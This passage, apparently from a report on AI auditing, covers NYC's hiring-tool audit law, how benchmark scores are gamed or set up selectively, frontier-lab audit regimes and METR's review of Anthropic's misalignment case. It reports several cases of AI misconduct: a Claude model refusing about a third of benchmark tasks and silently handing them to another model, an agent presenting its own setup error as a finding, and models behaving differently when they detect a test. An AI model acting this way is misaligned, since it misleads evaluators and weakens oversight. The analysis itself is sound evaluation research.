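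In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had looked at 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results.

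All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the review does not show how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Even a working hotline would miss most violations, because applicants cannot see how much weight an employer gives a tool's score.

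The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and get technical help from the city's technology office. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit itself to a full investigation of the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. DCWP cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence for an agency that had hardly looked. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

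Enforcement may have become tougher in 2026. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm WilmerHale reports that DCWP has more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and expects the agency to be more aggressive in general. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

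Illinois and Connecticut have chosen not to require bias audits. As Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains, Illinois has banned AI with a discriminatory effect on employment decisions since January 2026. Connecticut will require notices to applicants from October 2027 and lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers there a reason to test their tools thoroughly, whereas in New York a published test may mainly help the people suing the employer.

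### Which part of the law failed

The law's narrow scope probably did the most damage, though nobody can measure how much. Interviewees who knew how the city drafted the law told Groves and colleagues that vendors and large employers had lobbied for a weaker definition. A better metric or a stricter auditor makes no difference if an employer has decided that the law doesn't apply to it. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any tool that reduces an applicant to a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. If there were also a public register of audits, an inspector could see which employers were missing from it.

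Stricter enforcement would have dealt with in-house auditors, late audits and results that employers never posted. It could not have stopped employer B from publishing 0.92, because that is legal. A pass mark of 0.8 would not have helped much by itself either. Employers near that mark would have had a stronger reason to look for favourable data, and the rules let them choose the period and region as long as they explain why.

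The metric is easier to defend. A ratio of selection rates is a sensible first check for unequal outcomes, and two audits based on comparable data would give comparable figures. The median rule for scores was a mistake that the city could correct with a short rule change. Leaving out job performance was more serious, but the law was meant to expose discrimination, and measuring performance would have made each audit slower and more expensive.

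The audit rule uses the independent auditor for the wrong task. Once the data are assembled, the calculation takes a few divisions, which the vendor could do as well as anyone. An independent auditor is more useful for deciding which applicants belong in the data and checking that none are missing, but the law gives auditors no right to the vendor's records and no instructions for sampling them. If the city specified the data as strictly as the formula and required vendors to keep the records, an inspector could recalculate any suspicious ratio, and employers would have less need to hire an auditor every year.

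## Language model benchmarks: a shared test that suppliers can prepare for

If a specification fixes the data as well as the formula, a supplier can run a test itself and others can check the result. This works well in MLPerf, a set of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for the speed of AI hardware and software. Chatbots have shared benchmarks too, but a supplier can prepare a chatbot for the questions, which is much harder for outsiders to detect than a false report of a chip's speed.

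### MLPerf: suppliers run the test and competitors check it

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes the tasks and rules for the MLPerf benchmarks. The training benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a fixed quality, and the inference benchmark measures how fast it runs a trained model. One inference scenario sends all the requests at once, while another sends them at random times and requires the system to answer nearly all of them within a time limit.

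The quality target stops suppliers from trading too much accuracy for speed. In an image recognition task used for many years, the reference model labelled 76.46% of images correctly, and an entry had to reach 99% of that, or about 75.7%. A supplier could round the model's internal numbers to save time, as long as its accuracy still met this target.

In the closed division, everyone runs the same model under the same restrictions, so differences in speed come from the hardware and software. In the open division, suppliers may change the model, which leaves room for new ideas but makes results harder to compare. Entrants must also state whether customers can already buy or rent the system. This addresses a problem found in NIST's face recognition tests, where the software a company submits may differ from what it sells.

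Software from MLCommons sends the requests and times the answers. Extra runs test for certain tricks, such as reusing a stored answer to a repeated request instead of computing it again. Entrants then submit their code and logs, and competitors can object to violations before MLCommons publishes the results. MLCommons can also have an auditor examine selected entries.

In peer review, competitors check each other's results. They know where a rival might cut corners, and they gain from catching it. But they have little reason to object to something they all do, such as tuning their software for the exact models in the benchmark. Suppliers also choose which tasks to enter, so a chip that is slow at one task may be missing from the results for that task.

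### Why a chatbot's score is harder to check

Knowing the test in advance does little harm in MLPerf's closed division. The supplier has to use the prescribed model, and the customer is paying for models to run faster. A customer who doubts the result can rent the same machine and time it.

Outsiders rarely know what text a chatbot's supplier used to train its model. If that text included the test questions and their answers, the model can score well without having the ability being tested. Suppose a model can solve 60% of some type of problem on its own and has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test. It will score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 70%, and an auditor who repeats the test will get the same result.

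### One model, two scores

Even if no questions have leaked, a score depends on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions on each turn, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. To score 100%, it must complete every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline, which comes from people playing for the first time.

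ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two set-ups. In the standard one, every model has the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it selects. With a "provider adapter", the model also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and the supplier's software condenses the history of long games.

| | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
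| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude leads on the standard set-up, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. The standard scores for Claude, GPT-6.2 and Gemini come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz put Claude's standard score at 79% in November, which would also place it ahead of GPT-6.2. Claude's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model. For the other models in the table, that score matches the adapter result, so Claude's 97.7% is presumably an adapter result too.

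Scores also depend on how much reasoning the tester allows. On the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the highest setting, 17.5% at the low setting and, oddly, 35.2% with no reasoning. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. OpenAI could therefore have accurately reported a score as low as 17.5% or as high as 99.9% for the same model on the same benchmark.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued for different test conditions in July. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the official set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model scored 38.3%. That is about five times 7.8%, but about three times the 13.3% that the model had scored on the benchmark's public games,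 which matches the tripling in the title. The 7.8% and 38.3% scores therefore probably come from different games as well as different set-ups.

OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out settings specific to one supplier so that comparisons are fair. If a customer will use OpenAI's own interface with both settings switched on, OpenAI's figure is the better guide. The standard set-up is better for comparing suppliers, although a common interface may still favour some of them. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage.

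ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. It published both for GPT-6 Astra on launch day, but OpenAI based its announcement that it had reached artificial general intelligence on the 99.9% result, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A specification could prevent such selective quotation by naming one set-up for all published scores, but it would need revising whenever suppliers added a feature that customers use.

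Testers sometimes have to check which model produced the answers. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and handed them partway through to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the switch appeared in a separate log entry and not in the answer. The evaluators noticed and compared Fable 5 with its rivals twice, once on the tasks it had completed alone and once on all the tasks, including those it had handed over.

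### Leaked questions and selected variants

Suppliers train models on enormous amounts of web text, which may include questions from popular tests without the supplier intending it. This problem is called contamination. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI measured its effect by writing about 1,200 new school maths problems in the style of a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about as well on both sets. Contamination can change a ranking because it raises some models' scores more than others.

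A supplier can also train a model on a type of question without having any of the actual questions. After Claude Opus 5 made a large gain on ARC-AGI-3, Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. According to The Decoder, its gain over its predecessor was far smaller on Witness. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

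Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Training on similar games is not cheating, and it may well make the model better at other things. But it makes the score a weaker measure of how the model handles unfamiliar problems, which ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test.

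A supplier can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a rating similar to those in chess. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released its Llama 4 models. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had shared about 30%. When the researchers trained a model on such data, its win rate on a related test more than doubled. (Several of them worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies.)

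The site's operator, LMArena, replied that its policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to every supplier. It disputed some of the paper's figures. It also argued that a released model's rating is based on new votes, so a variant that did well in private testing only by luck would lose its advantage.

If a supplier tests 27 equally good variants, and chance variation in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated one will appear about 20 points better than average. New votes will remove that whole advantage. If the variants also differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-rated one will appear about 45 points above average, and new votes will remove only about 9 of those points. The remaining 36 reflect a real preference among the site's visitors, which may be for a friendlier tone rather than for more accurate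 answers.

A supplier can also submit a different model for testing from the one it releases. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised a rating of 1,417 on LMArena, second on the site, for an experimental version that it had adapted for conversation and that the public could not get. LMArena, an outside operator, had counted the votes correctly, but the downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as the site expected, and it changed its rules.

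Some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, much as Volkswagen's cars did in laboratory emissions tests. Even an accurate score may therefore not describe their ordinary behaviour.

### A tie on the index and a 17-point gap at work

Epoch AI, a research group, has compared models' scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, with their performance on tasks its staff do regularly. Staff grade the output by the criteria they would apply to a colleague. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, 17 percentage points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index.

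Someone choosing between these models for research work would learn little from their tie on the index. An earlier round produced a milder mismatch in the other direction. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 was slightly behind. Both models scored 65% in the manual evaluation.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why 65% is still a failed task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on answer length that was too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as a major finding about the models. Most of the experiment may have been fine, but a human had to find the mistake before anyone could use the results. A benchmark that awards points for each correct step would understate the effect of one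 such error.

The hand-graded comparison also has weaknesses. The October round had only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference over 11 tasks has a standard error of 25 / √11, or about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would then be a little more than twice the standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing it makes sense if the aim is to find out what AI can't yet do, but it lowers the average score and makes later rounds hard to compare with earlier ones.

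Other organisations would also find it hard to reuse the tasks as a standard, because the criteria reflect Epoch's taste in graphics and research, and grading takes hours of expert time. The same features probably make the test a good guide for Epoch itself. As in a hospital's trial of a sepsis model on its own patients, the people who run the test would also use the product.

### Sixteen correct answers in a row

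Most benchmarks report how often a model's answer is right on a single try. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) investigated in *Humanity's First Exam* how much this measure leaves out when a user needs the right answer every time. They wrote 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered each question six times.

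If *c* of the six answers are right, the chance that at least one of four answers drawn from them is right, and the chance that all four are, are

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − *c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose a model gets five of the six right. Its single-try accuracy is 83%, its chance of at least one success in four is 100%, and its chance of four successes is 5/15, or 33%.

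The researchers calculated the strictest measure by multiplying pass^4 across a family's four questions, so a model had to be right 16 times in a row.

| | One try | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 points apart on one try and more than 29 points apart on 16 tries. Readers can't work out the second column from the first. If errors were equally likely on every try, GPT-6.2 Astra would pass about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It does much better because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. A company that wants to automate a simple task can manage such errors more easily than random ones, because it can find the difficult cases in advance and give them to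 a person.

The result also depends on the reasoning setting. GPT-6.2 Astra falls to 74.3% on the stricter measure at low effort, while Gemini 4 Neon stays at about 86%. Either supplier could choose the setting at which its own model comes first.

The scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. Volunteers without calculators or other tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the single-try score of every model in the table. Nobody tested whether a person could give 16 correct answers in a row.

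Kelly and colleagues work for Google, which sells Gemini, and they used a Gemini model to grade the answers. OpenAI's models still took the first two places, and when a Claude model checked the answers marked wrong, it flagged only 3% as possibly right. Other decisions had larger effects. The researchers counted refusals as failures, which lowered Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. That rule is reasonable for harmless questions, but Anthropic might have chosen a different one if it had written the test.

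### What NIST and MLCommons specify

With so many choices available, a written standard for running benchmarks would be useful. In January 2026 NIST published a draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. Under the draft, an evaluator should define what the test is for, choose benchmarks that suit that purpose, plan and record the set-up, check the runs for faults, estimate the statistical uncertainty and make only claims that the results support.

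Like the EU's planned accuracy standard, the guidance is a method for choosing a test. It does not prescribe a benchmark, a set-up or a pass mark, so an evaluator could follow it carefully and report either 70.3% or 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, as long as the report described the set-up and did not claim too much. The guidance would still improve on current practice, because nearly all the published results in Reuel and colleagues' collection lacked at least one basic setting.

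Choosing a suitable benchmark is difficult. In October Epoch announced verdicts on four benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart report that it verified one and found flaws in three. Epoch could not judge four others because there was too little information about them. An evaluator who uses a flawed benchmark will get a wrong answer even if they follow NIST's process and document their work well.

MLCommons released the safety benchmark AILuminate in December 2024. It measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and hate speech. The first version had about 24,000 prompts, half of them public for practice and half hidden for the official test. A group of AI models judges the answers against written rules.

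The benchmark also has five grades. A chatbot is "excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its answers break the rules. The other grades compare it with a reference based on openly available models. It is "very good" if its violation rate is less than half the reference's, "good" at up to one and a half times that rate, "fair" at up to three times and "poor" above that. If the reference has a violation rate of 1%, a chatbot at 0.9% is "good". If MLCommons later adopts a safer reference with a rate of 0.4%, the same chatbot becomes "fair" without having changed. Relative grades can therefore become stricter as the industry improves, but they don't establish how many unacceptable answers society should tolerate.

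The first version of AILuminate tested single questions, so its results showed little about how a chatbot responds when a user gradually persuades it to help over a conversation. Suppliers can also choose which version of their system to submit. A business using the results has to decide whether the 12 categories cover the harms that matter to its customers. A bank, for instance, may worry more about wrong answers on mortgage terms than about most of those categories.

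MLCommons lets suppliers run its MLPerf speed tests themselves, but it runs the official AILuminate safety test for them, using hidden prompts. It evidently expects peer review to catch false speed claims, but no review of logs could rule out that a supplier had trained its model on the safety prompts.

### Who holds the questions

Keeping test questions secret is the most direct remedy for contamination, and NIST uses hidden images in face recognition for the same reason. Someone other than the supplier must hold the secret material. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports record scores only on unpublished tasks, to reduce contamination and tuning to the test.

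Test questions are hard to keep secret when evaluating the leading commercial models, because suppliers don't hand over the software and the evaluator has to send the questions to their servers. ARC Prize calls the tasks it uses this way "semi-private". When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a requirement to retain users' data, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed the questions. It later published scores for that model on its two older benchmarks but lists none for ARC-AGI-3. An independent tester therefore depends on the supplier's terms of service, and a supplier that expected a poor result could make those terms unacceptable.

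Whoever holds a test's questions may also have an interest in the result. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions, and Google holds the other 432 privately. Epoch faced criticism in early 2025 when it emerged that OpenAI had paid for Epoch's maths benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and it prepared a separate set that OpenAI could not see. There is no sign that either arrangement distorted a score, but a rival supplier has to take this on trust, and a shared test should make such trust unnecessary.

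New questions solve the problem for a while, because a model can't have memorised questions written after its training ended. But somebody must keep writing them and check that they are as hard as the old ones, or a rise in scores may only mean that the new questions were easier. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, paying $115 per 90-minute session, or about $57,500 before bonuses if each person attended one session. Within a year, models had reached 100% with the adapter, and the organisation is now preparing a fourth version. Suppliers could share this expense, but if they also wrote the questions, they would know them in advance.

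Suppliers can publish their own settings, so full disclosure of the set-up seems to need no outsider. It would have made the difference between 70.3% and 100% obvious to anyone who read the details. Disclosure also shows readers when results have been selected. Zeng and colleagues, who used their own software to raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.35%, disclosed that they had rerun every game with a score below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, so a careful reader can discount the figure.

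But disclosure does not show that the description is true. Someone has to repeat the test to confirm it, which can be expensive. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning settings in each of its two set-ups, at a total listed cost of about $359,000. Even then, the adapter carried reasoning from one move to the next that OpenAI keeps hidden, so the outside tester could switch the feature on and record the score but could not see that reasoning.

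## Frontier AI developers: outside audits without an agreed specification

The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as "frontier" models, are hiring outside auditors before anyone has agreed what those auditors should measure. Advocates of standards hope instead that a detailed test will come first and make the auditor unnecessary. Frontier models also pose risks that a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure, such as whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or would break into another company's computers while working on a task. Neither risk has an agreed formula of the kind used for head injuries in cars or false matches in face recognition.

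### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on the safety of frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, though the White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX. Each company promised four layers of checks. First, internal controls will monitor what its models can do and how they behave, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team will check that the controls work, and an outside party will check them again. Finally, an independent board committee will receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

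Under the commitments quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company designs a monitoring program to catch 80% of its models' attempts to enter systems they shouldn't, and an auditor confirms that the program does so. The control is operating as intended, but if the models make 1,000 such attempts in a year, it misses 200. The quoted commitments don't set an acceptable number of misses.

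Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define the assessor's qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai is right about the gap, but runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit if the rules excluded less qualified competitors.

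The companies agreed on a schedule at a meeting with the White House's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Each will have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aims to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for setting standards for the controls they will assess. The schedule does not include a deadline for the auditors to finish.

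Involving an auditor early could be useful, because an auditor who sees a draft standard can warn the company that some part of it would be impossible to check. But the more the auditor helps design a control, the less objective its later verdict on that control will be. For this reason, New York's hiring law excludes auditors who helped develop the tool being audited.

According to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, the task force has no statutory authority and can do little if a company misses a date. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so the companies under audit may end up writing the criteria.

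### Illinois audits developers against their own promises

Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts in January 2028 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

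The law requires these developers to write, publish and update a safety framework. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must address catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the company's own use of its models. An auditor, who must have no financial interest in the developer, checks whether the developer has complied with its framework. Carahsoft, a technology reseller, writes that a summary and a redacted version of the audit report must be published within 30 days and also sent to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

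This gives developers a reason to write vaguely. Suppose one company promises to "assess biological risks before each release", and another promises to delay any model that helps untrained volunteers complete more than a fifth of the steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure. The first company will almost certainly pass its audit, while the second could fail even though its promise is much more useful to the public. Publishing the frameworks should limit this, since customers and journalists can compare them and ask why one is so vague.

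The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine.

California and Virginia have started by working on rules for auditors. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of these measures, describes two complementary Californian laws in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. One has a state agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, which check AI developers. The other creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

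| | What it requires | Who may assess | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An independent assessment of internal controls (voluntary) | An "independent external auditor or evaluator", not further defined | Whether the controls work as the company intended |
| Illinois | A yearly audit of large developers from 2028 | A qualified third party with no financial interest in the developer | The developer's own published framework |
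| California | Registration of AI auditors | Registered auditors | Working groups will write standards for verification organisations |
| Virginia | A study of how to license auditors | Undecided | Undecided |

Proposals in Congress also differ on whether guidelines or mandatory testing should come first. Under the VET AI Act, which Senator John Hickenlooper introduced in 2024, NIST would write voluntary guidelines for outside assessors, but developers would not have to hire one. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The government would choose and run the tests, so developers could not pick a lenient auditor.

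Federal testing has so far relied on developers' consent. The consultancy EY describes voluntary agreements from May 2026 that gave CAISI, a centre within NIST, access to several developers' models before release. An executive order then formalised the opportunity for such reviews, after the administration had shelved an earlier draft over concerns about innovation.

Most other governments have no binding rule for model developers either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required model developers by law to evaluate their models. Several governments have set up bodies that evaluate AI, but almost none of these bodies can act on what they find.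 A government without a frontier developer also can't easily send an auditor into a company on another continent.

### An audit of the company as well as the model

The law specifies little about what a frontier audit should contain, and the most detailed account is a proposal from January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues). It defines the practice as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best.

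The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. For each risk, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because testing one model can lead to the wrong conclusion about the risk. Suppose that, in a test of 10,000 prompts, a chatbot refuses every request for help with a weapon. If the company stores the model on a poorly protected server, a thief could copy it and retrain it to answer. The company's own staff may also use a more capable version, without the refusals, months before any customer sees it. The test result would be correct but would reveal neither problem.

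This is a better argument for auditing company practices than the usual one for management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, because here the procedures themselves contribute to the hazard. But auditing them wouldn't show how accurate the model's answers are.

The proposal also grades audits by how much confidence their findings deserve, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Basis for the findings | Brundage and colleagues' assessment |
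|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly concerns a particular system | The best of current practice, and a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of company-level risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions; at AAL-4, enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

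Auditors need more access as the level of assurance and the scope of the audit increase. This may include access to the model's internal workings, records of its training and the company's use of computing power, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI program could summarise material too sensitive even for that, though the auditors would then have to trust the program.

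A high level does not mean that the company did well, since an AAL-2 audit can conclude with considerable confidence that a company's security is bad. The scale is useful because "audited" alone could mean a week spent testing a chatbot or six months spent examining the company's records. However, a developer could easily advertise "AAL-2" as if it were a safety grade.

The proposal gives auditors more freedom than New York's hiring law does. They would follow a standardised process but could define their own metrics and criteria, instead of only validating the ones the company had picked. An auditor could therefore replace a bad test instead of repeating it, but readers would find it hard to compare two companies with different auditors. (Some of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and would gain from the demand it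 hopes to create.)

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, published a review on 20 October 2026 that shows what an assessor can conclude without a pass mark. Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims that the company did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

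METR was much more critical of the evidence. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led its reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of the case for it. A pass-or-fail verdict would have left out this distinction, which is the most useful part of the review. If limited capabilities keep the risk low, each more capable model weakens the conclusion, even if the company leaves its safeguards unchanged. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state such assumptions in the report, so that a finding lapses automatically when they stop being true.

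Part of the difficulty of ruling out misalignment is statistical. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

at 95% confidence. After 3,000 perfect tests, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, that allows about 1,000 incidents a day. A standard could fix the number of tests and the tolerable rate, once someone had decided what it was. But this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, and if a model can recognise a test, running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

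Whether METR's review was an audit is debatable. According to an earlier note, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its work on Anthropic's report fits the strict definition of an audit poorly, because there was no prior standard for how strong a case against misalignment should be. That does not make the review less informative than New York's audits, which follow a fixed formula and often reveal very little.

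### Gujarat's factories: who picks and pays the auditor

Developers normally choose their own assessors and negotiate the terms. The best evidence on how this affects audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change these rules for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 factories.

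The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements put the share at 59%. A suspicious number of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied, and factories cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in response. That is a modest cut, enough to move a factory from the median to about the 42nd percentile if emissions were normally distributed. The worst polluters made most of the reductions.

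The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without repeat checks might have produced auditors who were independent but lazy, and repeat checks might have made auditors more honest even if their clients still paid them.

The lesson about incentives probably applies even more strongly to AI. An auditor with 100 clients of equal size risks 1% of its income by upsetting one of them. An auditor that works only for the six companies that signed the White House accord, each paying the same amount, risks about 17%. A central fund that paid assessors would remove most of this pressure. The EU has a similar arrangement for a few high-risk systems, in which the Commission appoints the assessor and the supplier pays. Brundage and colleagues also call for new ways to pay auditors, disclosure of financial ties, standard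 contract terms that discourage companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between audit firms and developers.

Random assignment is harder to copy with so few developers and assessors. If three organisations can do the work and two have ties to the developer, only one is left to assign.

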